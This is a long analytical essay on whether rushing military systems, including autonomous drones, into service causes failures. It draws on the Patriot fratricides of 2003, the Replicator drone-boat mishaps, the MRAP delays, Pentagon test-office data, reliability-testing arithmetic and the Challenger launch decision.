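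The rush to deploy explains the missing tests better than it explains the failed intercepts, because hitting one object with another in space was very hard on any schedule. By late 1999 the Welch panel counted only two successes against targets resembling long-range warheads above the atmosphere, and at least eight failures. More time might not have produced a reliable interceptor, but it would have given the government a better idea of how reliable its interceptors were.

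### The Patriot and the two aircraft it shot down

The US Army fielded the Patriot in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft, so it was not rushed into service for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By then, the Army had used it mainly against ballistic missiles since the 1991 Gulf War. In automatic mode, the Patriot fires at whatever its computer has classed as a threat unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's present definition.

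The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, he judged it a mistake to reuse the mode in the Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and it is much easier to confuse one object with another.

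In the early hours of 23 March 2003, Kuwaiti time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classed it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery. When the system got no reply to the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, the battery's crew fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator, named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

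After that, commanders tried to slow the system down by keeping its launchers on standby, so that the automatic mode could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. This protected aircraft only as long as everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in. Later in the invasion, electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes he meant only that they should prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

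#### Known faults that nobody had fixed

Operational tests had shown repeatedly that the Patriot could misclassify what its radar detected. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of test reports and assessments. He found that software upgrades had never fully fixed the problem and that operators' training had not covered it. The Army assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes but had not tested whether they could.

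Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on the automatic mode. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses in the Gulf War the year before. He recalls that his warning had no effect. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is Hawley's account of his own foresight, so it calls for some caution, but the old test reports support him.

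The electronic challenge was also a known weakness. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, found that the encrypted version, Mode 4, had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

However, Mode 4's general record does not fully explain the loss of the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working that night. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's own unit had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. The fault was new to the crew, and their ground staff had found the unit working before take-off.

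#### Faults of training and doctrine

Better radar software would not have fixed the remaining problems. The British inquiry found that the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

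Crews had also become less able to question what they saw. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that operators had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had weakened. According to Hawley, the Army had cut training and the experience level of its crews after the Gulf War, and its own investigators criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". These faults made the technical ones worse, because crews cannot allow for errors they have not been told about.

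The crew had about one minute to decide according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. The two may be timing different parts of the engagement. A well-trained crew with a minute could have radioed the neighbouring battery to ask about the track, but with ten seconds it could have done little except accept or reject the computer's answer. This crew had been trained to accept it.

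#### How far haste explains the shootdowns

Haste explains only a small part of what happened. The British finding that comes closest to it is that the battery went to war while its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and lacked a full picture of nearby aircraft. The inquiry thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado. It also suspected that the poor connection had made it harder for the battery to get the codes for Mode 1, a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

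Waiting for that equipment might have saved Main and Williams, but it would not have fixed the misclassification that testers had reported years before. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. That seems a better explanation than a deadline, because the Army had run the tests but did not act on the results.

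The Patriot also did the job the Army had sent it to do. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged that it had stopped eight and probably the ninth. The board called this a "substantial success". Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and the Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, which is the rate that matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly. An officer deciding whether to trust the computer's next warning should care more that American crews fired on only 11 targets and two of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft.

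After White's death the Air Force stopped letting Patriot units fire without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. So neglecting the faults eventually lost the Army the use of the weapon as well.

Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested new software a few years later. The people who requested the software's release nevertheless said that all was well and mostly ignored the human errors and poor training that the test had exposed.

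### Replicator and the drone boats of 2025

By August 2025, the end of Hicks's two-year deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems. That was fewer than Hicks had announced, but officials have still called the program a success. They have a case if its main aim was to show that the Pentagon could buy small drones faster than usual.

Missing the target does not show that the systems were badly tested. Factories may have been slow, money may have been short, or somebody may have refused to accept systems that were not ready. The department rarely discusses its reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

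The most publicized drone failures of 2025 happened in tests. In May the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, software made by the American defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them adrift as a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from the Wall Street Journal article *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Navy personnel wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had "misguided" the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

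Two accidents followed that summer. In one, a support boat was towing a drone made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. Weeks later, in July, a fast-moving drone boat hit a stationary one off California (The Maritime Executive, *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*, 2025). BlackSea had built one and its rival Saronic the other. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

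The evidence is too weak to count any of these as Replicator's own tests. In the Reuters report, Jeans placed the collision among a series of setbacks in the Pentagon's push to build a fleet of autonomous vessels, a broader effort than Replicator even if the two overlap. The Journal's account describes the May launch as a Navy exercise. The accidents suggest that the software was immature in the summer when Replicator's deadline fell, but they do not show that the deadline caused the faults.

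Anduril has answered criticism of this kind, but in reply to reports about its aerial drones, not the boats. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, one of its Altius drones fell from 2.4 kilometres during a test over a Florida air base, and a Ghost X helicopter drone crashed during US Army training in Germany. Company spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that the failures it had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that Anduril pushes its systems to the limit to learn from what happens and improve them.

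The reply is right about testing in general. A company whose prototypes never fail is probably not testing them hard enough, and it is far better for 30 boats to stop working in an exercise than in a war. The reply is less convincing about failures in the field, where people depend on the equipment. Reuters had asked about combat in Ukraine as well as tests.

Engineers also learn very little from some failures. Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's head of acquisition in 1998, said of missile defence flights that "we learn more from success than failure", as Disarmament Diplomacy reported. If a boat idles at launch, engineers discover a fault in the launch, but the test ends before they can see whether the boat can avoid a fishing vessel or cope with jamming. They have to fix the first fault and test again, which leaves less time to find the others if the delivery date stays the same.

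### What three chosen cases cannot show

These programmes are well documented partly because something went wrong or fell short. Rushed systems that work don't prompt inquiries. Suppose 100 weapons enter service, 40 of them rushed and 60 not, and a quarter of each group fails badly. Investigators would write 25 reports, ten of them about rushed weapons. Someone who read only those ten would find haste in every one and might well blame it, even though the rushed weapons failed no more often than the others.

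The Patriot is a partial exception. Its newest interceptor, the PAC-3, belonged to one of the four programmes that the Welch panel had reviewed when it warned of a rush to failure. Yet the Defense Science Board found that the PAC-3 had worked well against Iraqi missiles in the 2003 war, though most of the interceptors fired were of an older type. The panel's warning may have given the PAC-3's engineers more time, or the panel may have been too pessimistic about that programme. However, a PAC-3 also killed Lieutenant White.

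Inquiries have their own bias, because investigators who look hard for causes will generally find some. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors in a single missile launch. Several, such as the broad settings and the crew's training, must also have been present on days when the battery harmed nobody. Hawley thought the Army's investigators had judged with hindsight when they recommended reprimanding the officer who had not called off the shot at the F/A-18.

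The missile shield shows one way a deadline can do damage, which is by using up the time engineers would have spent finding and correcting faults. To learn how often that happens, researchers would need to choose systems by their schedules, without knowing how they turned out, and compare failures in the rushed and unrushed ones. The central record of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could supply some of the data if it also recorded how much of each system's planned testing was done before fielding.

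## What waiting costs, and what more testing can show

An engineer who wants three more weeks to test the imaginary drone and an official who wants it now disagree about how much harm troops suffer while they wait and how much harm the extra testing would prevent. Neither is easy to estimate, but even rough estimates would show where the two disagree.

### The armoured trucks that Marines requested in 2005

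On 17 February 2005 the deputy commander of a Marine force deployed to Iraq signed an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, or MRAPs. An MRAP is a heavy armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a bomb in the road. Although MRAPs have human drivers and so are not autonomous systems, this is one of the best documented cases of troops being harmed because they lacked equipment.

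The Marines were using Humvees, which are lighter and have flat bottoms. In June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps ordered that factory-armoured Humvees replace all the others in Iraq. Their production line was already running, so this was the fastest way to get better protection. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), the command that handled urgent requests then treated the Humvees as the solution, stopped work on the MRAP request in August, and never put it to the council that could have approved a purchase. An information technology specialist closed the request in November 2006. The head of the Marine Corps told the auditors he had not meant to rule out MRAPs.

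By then commanders in Iraq had asked again, for 185 vehicles in May 2006 and 1,000 more in July, and this time the Pentagon began a joint programme. The defense secretary made it the department's top purchasing priority in May 2007. By November 2008 the department had shipped 12,073 MRAPs.

The auditors traced the halt to the decision about Humvees, not to any test. Trucks like those requested were already on sale, and the Marines had sent a few to Iraq in 2004. Officials released money for 122 bomb-disposal versions in April 2005, and the first was in service by August. The staff who reviewed the February request discussed cost, how a force that travels light would support such heavy trucks, and whether any vehicle met the request in full. They also discussed reliability, because some of the trucks in Iraq kept breaking down. Cost was a real problem, since the bomb-disposal trucks cost about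 $755,000 each, more than three times as much as an armoured Humvee.

Paperwork and manufacturing also caused delays. An audit of 29 urgent Marine requests found that just identifying and validating a solution took about six months on average, according to POGO's *Government Audit*. In 2007 the Department of Defense Inspector General advised the Marines to keep charging penalties for late deliveries on one armoured vehicle contract.

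How many people died because of the delay is disputed. In January 2008 Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, accused it of "gross mismanagement" in an internal report. According to Fox News' *Pentagon inspector general to probe delay in mine resistant vehicle deliveries*, he alleged that a delay of nearly two years had led to hundreds of combat casualties (dead and wounded). The Marine Corps asked for an outside investigation but stood by its decisions on the vehicles, Castelli reported. The Inspector General found no evidence of criminal negligence, but concluded that the department had known about the threat from mines and about mine-resistant vehicles before the insurgency began in 2003. Neil Abercrombie, who chaired a House subcommittee on land forces, spoke of "terrible misjudgments", according to Inside Defense.

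The Inspector General found that experience in the war showed a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee, but did not give a death toll. Estimating how many people an earlier purchase would have spared requires guessing how many MRAPs would have arrived and when. Suppose that in some month bombs hurt 100 Marines in Humvees, and that an earlier purchase would have put 40 of them in MRAPs. Eight to ten of the 40 would still have been hurt, so the MRAPs would have spared 30 to 32 people. If the factories could have built only enough MRAPs for ten of the 100, about eight people would have been spared. People who accept the same ratio are therefore still likely to differ in their estimates of the harm.

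The officer who signed the request later told the auditors that the armoured Humvee had met the threat at the time. He said he had expected MRAPs within two to five years, because he thought the insurgents would find a way round the Humvee's armour. The auditors pointed out that his request was marked urgent and priority 1. As he said he had expected, the insurgents adapted to the better Humvees. In the summer of 2006 they began placing more bombs under vehicles, where the armour was weakest. A month without MRAPs probably did much more harm by then than it had in early 2005.

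### Whether tests make programmes late

Officials who want to shorten testing often assume that tests delay weapons. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, examined that assumption in *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). It studied 115 delayed programmes among the 320 it was overseeing. The delays were generally at least six months, and one was 15 years.

| Reason for delay | Programmes, out of 115 | Share |
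|---|---|---|
| Tests revealed a fault that engineers had to address | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in running the tests | 26 | 23% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because most programmes had several reasons. Problems in running the tests were never the only reason. They were most common in the Navy, where they affected 16 of 43 programmes, often because a ship or practice target was not available.

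The test office has an interest in this result, and it decided which reasons applied to each programme. It also counted reasons without estimating how many months each one had added, so a programme that lost two weeks to a missing target and two years to a faulty engine counts once in each row.

The delays also mostly affected official decisions, and troops did not always have to wait for their equipment. For example, the decision to begin full production of the Reaper drone came more than seven years late, but deliveries were unaffected. The Army kept buying Patriot missiles for years without a full-production decision.

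GAO, which had less reason to defend testing, reached a similar conclusion in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). Congress was then considering legislation to curb the test office, according to Inside Defense's *New GAO report refutes notion DOD weapons testers impede acquisition programs*. GAO asked the armed services which programmes had serious disputes with the office, and they named 42 of 454. GAO then studied ten of the worst and found large effects on cost or schedule in only three: a destroyer, the F-35 fighter and an aircraft carrier.

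The disputes over the destroyer and the F-35 were mainly about hundreds of millions of dollars for test equipment, while the dispute over the carrier was about time. The test office wanted to set off an explosion in the water near the ship before its first deployment, to see which systems failed. That could have delayed the deployment by one to six months. The Navy had wanted to run the test on the next carrier instead, which would have meant finding any weaknesses five to seven years later.

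Testing also costs less than its critics might expect, although the figure depends on which tests and costs are included. In 78 programmes, operational testing added an average of about 1 percent to the total cost of buying the system. A RAND study cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) put all testing at 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Both sets of figures can be right, because the larger ones include developmental tests and are shares of development costs, which exclude production.

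#### The test and the fault

Suppose three weeks of test flights reveal that the imaginary drone mistakes tractors for tanks, and engineers then need two months to correct it. Cancelling the flights would save all eleven weeks, but the troops would get a drone that attacks tractors. Testing accounts for only three weeks of the delay, since the other two months are spent correcting a fault the drone already had.

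Developers can misuse this distinction, because running tests does sometimes cause delay. The Marine Corps requested a stronger combat helmet as an urgent need, and the programme fell about 12 months behind. Shortly before the first test, the test office had issued a common standard for all military helmets, and the Marines had to change their procedures. The helmet failed the first test, partly because of problems with the test methods, and passed with revised methods in late 2011. The manufacturer then changed its production process, which weakened the helmet, and it failed a small-arms test in June 2012. A redesigned version passed in April 2013.

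Programme officials blamed the new standard for part of the delay, while the test office blamed most of it on the manufacturer and on extra tests that the programme had chosen to run. GAO reported both accounts but did not say how much of the 12-month delay came from each cause. One smaller delay clearly came from the testing method. Inspectors tested samples from batches of a single size, which slowed deliveries because a unit could not be equipped until every size had arrived. The Marines had wanted to mix sizes in each batch, but nobody could find a sound way to test a mixed batch.

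A requirement can also be wrong, in which case time spent meeting it is wasted. An independent panel found that some reliability requirements for a Marine Corps radar had no clear connection to its mission. Engineers could have spent months improving a number that made no difference to the radar's users. Before granting more time, a client should ask what would happen in the field if the system kept failing the requirement it hasn't met.

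Independent testers can speed up delivery. The Army had failed several times to deploy an upgraded database of fingerprints and other biometric records when two military commands asked the test office to step in. The office disagreed with the Army's testers about the plan, but programme officials told GAO that the office's involvement had helped them test and deploy the system on schedule.

The evidence in both reviews is more than ten years old and comes mostly from big conventional programmes. Earlier history is less favourable to testing. Early laser-guided bombs worked but spent years in limited use, and Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, names long testing cycles as one reason, along with disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine.

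### What else holds up military AI

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who wrote his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI. Testing is one of them. He uses autonomous drones as his main example:

- **Technical limits.** Recognition models small enough to run on a drone perform roughly 30 percent worse than the versions in laboratories.
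- **Culture.** The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, although units had begun leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed.
- **Bureaucracy.** Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that administrative hurdles were a major reason for its disappointing results.
- **Politics.** Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an older drone to pay for one better suited to electronic warfare.
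- **Industry.** American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals.
- **Testing and evaluation.** Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, took years to reach service after an urgent request.
- **Integration.** In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis of Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.
- **Human oversight.** Pilots have reported waiting anywhere from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war.

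Fire Scout is a closer comparison for an autonomous drone than the MRAP. The Navy received the urgent request in 2011 and signed a contract in 2012. The aircraft flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give the aircraft up. Engineers were still developing the helicopter between 2013 and 2019, so the dates do not show how much of that time went on tests, though Steckler presents this as a case of slow testing. The later accidents also suggest that the aircraft had problems for testers to find.

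Steckler does not estimate how much delay each bottleneck causes, but his list is useful because it shows that several operate at once. If the operators of a new drone need five more weeks of training, the factory can spend those five weeks on extra testing without delaying the drone's use. Even a thoroughly proven aircraft can take a long time to arrive. The United States agreed to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, and the first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine has meanwhile cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it."

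A developer who asks for eight more weeks should therefore find out when troops could start using the system, because how much the delay harms them depends on that date rather than the delivery date in the contract. Testing can also shorten the wait after delivery. The warship captain might have installed the update if somebody had shown him how the software behaved in combat conditions.

### How many trials a claim needs

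Suppose the contract allows the drone to attack the wrong object in fewer than one flight in 100, and engineers fly it 50 times without a mistake. This is weak evidence that the drone meets the requirement, because a drone that went wrong twice as often as the contract allows would have more than a one in three chance of the same result.

The number of flights they need follows from a short calculation. If the chance of failure on each flight is p, the chance of success is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want a drone that is too unreliable to have little chance of passing, and by convention they often set that chance at 5 percent. So they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

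n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. They round the answer up to a whole flight. If a drone completes that many flights without a failure, the engineers have 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights without a failure | Working weeks at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | less than 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 |
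| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 |

The number of flights needed to demonstrate a failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate, so a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many flights. If a client demands a rate of one failure in 1,000 flights by a date ten weeks away, testing at 20 flights a day cannot demonstrate it, however good the drone is, because ten weeks allows only 1,400 of the roughly 3,000 flights needed.

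The same formula helps explain a dispute over how much to test the Army's new vehicle for laying assault bridges. The Army wanted to have it put the bridge down and pick it up 36 times. DOT&E calculated that the test needed at least 65 of these cycles, and the Army eventually planned 66. With no failures, 36 cycles would rule out a failure rate above about 8 percent, and 65 would rule out one above about 4.5 percent. Whether the tighter limit is worth 29 more cycles depends on what would happen to a column of tanks if the bridge got stuck.

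A good system can also fail the test. A drone that fails once in 1,000 flights is ten times better than the contract requires, but it still has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. The company could then reasonably say that it was unlucky. To guard against this, the two sides can agree on a longer test that allows one failure, which takes 473 flights for the same confidence. They should agree on this before testing starts, because a company that adds flights after each failure will eventually pass with a bad drone.

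A single failure can be the first sign of a recurring problem, though engineers are often tempted to dismiss it as a fluke. DOT&E described an electronic countermeasures programme in which people thought a problem was isolated until it came back in operational testing.

### Testing that makes a system better

The calculation above assumes that the drone stays the same throughout testing. But much testing is done to find and fix faults, and engineers call the resulting improvement reliability growth. Common faults tend to appear early. Once these are fixed, the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find, so each extra week of testing usually improves reliability less than the week before.

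In a common model, the failure rate is proportional to total test time raised to a negative power. If that power is −0.4, doubling the test time cuts the failure rate by about 24 percent. A drone that fails on 1 percent of flights after 100 hours of testing would fail on about 0.76 percent after 200 hours and 0.57 percent after 400. Halving the failure rate would take nearly six times the original test time.

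The exponent measures how well a team finds and fixes faults, and it can be much lower. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the test time cuts the failure rate by only 13 percent. If engineers record faults without correcting them, reliability does not improve. DOT&E has reported that operational tests keep turning up problems that earlier tests found but nobody fixed.

Predictions of growth also deserve scrutiny, because the managers of a troubled programme can promise that later testing will solve everything. The Marine Corps radar with the doubtful requirements entered limited production in March 2014 while people were still arguing about its reliability. The panel that reviewed it soon afterwards found the radar's growth analyses and predictions technically deficient.

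Machine-learning systems may follow the curve less smoothly than radars do. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which correcting one problem creates another. For example, developers who trained self-driving cars on crash data got cars that swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. A similar correction could make the drone less likely to mistake tractors for tanks but more likely to ignore tanks that are towing something.

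Engineers must also share a limited number of flights between fixing the system and showing that it works. Each fix makes the earlier flights weaker evidence about the current system, so a sensible schedule reserves some flights at the end, after all changes have stopped.

### When waiting is worth it

A delay is worth its price if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

failures avoided × harm per failure > weeks lost × harm per week without the system

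In an invented case, troops expect to fly a drone 500 times. It now fails on 1 percent of flights, and eight more weeks of testing and repair would bring that down to 0.5 percent. Waiting would cut the expected number of failures from 5 to 2.5 but leave the troops without the drone for those eight weeks. Dividing 8 by 2.5 gives 3.2, so waiting is worth it if one failure does more harm than 3.2 weeks without the drone.

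Suppose that a unit without the drone loses one soldier every four weeks whom the drone would have saved. Then waiting 3.2 weeks means an expected loss of 0.8 of a life. The unit should have the drone now if a typical failure means that it lands in a field and soldiers have to fetch it, but should wait if a typical failure kills a family in a car. The rule does not cover how to weigh the family against the soldiers, or whether the law permits the risk at all, so those decisions belong to the government client.

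The answer is sensitive to the details, so it pays to try several versions:

- If the eight weeks only bring the failure rate down to 0.8 percent, waiting avoids one failure, and that failure must do more harm than eight weeks without the drone.
- If the operators need five more weeks of training anyway, the delay really costs three weeks, and the threshold drops to 1.2 weeks.
- If the company can deliver now and install the improved software after eight weeks, waiting loses much of its advantage. At 20 flights a week, the troops would make 160 flights with the worse version, which adds 0.8 failures. The threshold rises to ten weeks.

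The last version is the best argument for delivering early. It works only if the update can reach drones at the front, and if the troops and people near them can survive the failures that happen before it does.

A company that was right to ask for one delay could easily be wrong to ask for another, because reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. With a reliability growth exponent of 0.4, a team that needed eight weeks to cut the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would need about 45 more to reach 0.25 percent. Over 500 flights, that would avoid only 1.25 failures, so the second delay would be worthwhile only if each failure did more harm than 36 weeks without the drone.

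A company and a ministry can both use the rule even if they reach different answers. If they write down their figures, they may find that they disagree only about whether the repair will take eight weeks or four months, and an independent engineer could help resolve that.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculations assume that every flight is an independent trial under the same conditions and that soldiers will use the drone in similar conditions, but in a war the enemy tries to make both assumptions false.

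**Adversaries adapt.** The insurgents in Iraq responded to better armour by moving their bombs. Steckler reports that US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. He also writes that China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. A failure rate measured before the enemy has seen the drone may be far too low. If enemy jammers change every two months, eight weeks of tests mostly show how the drone would have performed against the old jammers.

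Enemy adaptation weakens the case for some kinds of testing much more than others. Tests against a particular jammer go out of date quickly. What engineers learn about why a system mistakes a tractor for a tank stays useful for longer, because the difference between the two doesn't change when the enemy buys new equipment. When time is short, engineers should probably give priority to faults that would endanger bystanders whatever the enemy does. A week without the system can also become more harmful as the enemy adapts, as it did for the Marines waiting for MRAPs.

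**Field conditions differ from those on the test range.** Testers found that the Army's proposed site for the bridge trials was unrealistic and recommended another. In fiscal 2015, as in earlier years, DOT&E found problems in operational tests that earlier testing had missed. The Switchblade, the small attack drone that made up most of Replicator's deliveries, underperformed in Ukraine because its initial tests had not prepared it for such heavy jamming, according to Steckler. On a range without jammers, 299 perfect flights show only that the drone works without jamming, and another 299 would add almost nothing. Testers would learn more from a few dozen flights in dust, low sun and heavy interference.

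The Atlantic Council recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training. These tests can expose weaknesses, but they do not produce a reliable failure rate because nobody knows how often soldiers will meet those conditions. Engineers can honestly give a client a failure rate for the conditions they have sampled, along with a separate list of those they have not.

**Once a model is updated, it is no longer the system that was tested.** The helmet that passed in 2011 and failed in 2012 had changed only in how it was manufactured. The Marine Corps planned to run the radar's operational test on sets built with one semiconductor, although about 80 percent of the radars it intended to buy would use another. DOT&E insisted on including the newer version in the test, and the change contributed to a delay of about two years.

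Software changes much faster than either. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new AI models might encourage monthly changes to the drone's recognition model. If so, the three weeks of flights needed to rule out one failure in 100 would end about a week before the next version arrives. Replaying recorded flights through the new model could catch some errors in a day. But a recording cannot show where the drone would have flown if the new model had chosen differently, so the developer would still need to fly some of the tests again.

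## How deadline pressure affects judgements of readiness

A general who accepts a system's risks and a company that vouches for its safety both depend on someone having judged those risks correctly. If a deadline distorts that judgement, both may sign in good faith and be wrong. The best documented example is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which led to the deaths of all seven crew members.

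The shuttle carried a crew and people controlled the launch, so it was not an autonomous system, but the decision involved the same kinds of parties as the imaginary drone. Morton Thiokol, a private company, built the shuttle's solid rocket motors and had to certify in writing that they were ready to fly. Its client, NASA, was a government agency with a schedule to keep. The two argued over incomplete test data on the night before a launch, and they could have had the same argument about an uncrewed rocket.

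### The call on 27 January

Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the steel segments of the shuttle's two boosters. When the motor ignited, the pressure bent each joint slightly open, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

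The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the events before the launch from sworn testimony. Crosswinds had stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning. On the afternoon of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that temperatures well below freezing were forecast. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, told them to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, because McDonald wanted engineers, not programme managers, to make the decision.

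In a short call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's view was that the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a manager from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz did not raise the matter with the senior officials who ran the shuttle programme.

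The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Lund recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, hot gas had got past the first ring in both boosters and left soot in the grease behind it. Somebody on the line objected that this had also happened on a flight at 75°F. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

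Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told NASA that he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

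Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. The engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for his managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision without polling the engineers.

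At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers at the launch site and told them he would not want to defend the decision before a board of inquiry. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning, when the air temperature was 36°F (2°C), and broke apart 73 seconds later.

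### How the burden of proof moved

Before earlier flights, NASA had made Thiokol show that its motors were ready. On this night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Lund noticed the reversal only days later, although Boisjoly had felt it during the call.

Inconclusive evidence is enough to stop a launch if engineers must show that it is safe, but not if they must show that it is dangerous. Nobody could have met the second standard before the Challenger launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail even on that flight, so an engineer who said that they would all fail would have been wrong.

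The next morning, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch tower might damage it. Its representative told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers took this as a caution and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also thought that NASA had again seemed to want proof of danger. The ice did not cause the accident. A developer who thinks a system is unready should therefore say "no" and then give the reason, because a client in a hurry can hear "we cannot assure you" as consent.

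The company and the agency also relied on each other's confidence. Hardy would not overrule the contractor, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Instead, Thiokol's managers reconsidered after hearing Marshall's reading of the data. At five the next morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about the discussion and showed him the recommendation Kilminster had signed. Lucas testified that this was why he did not take the matter further. The officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute, and the launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

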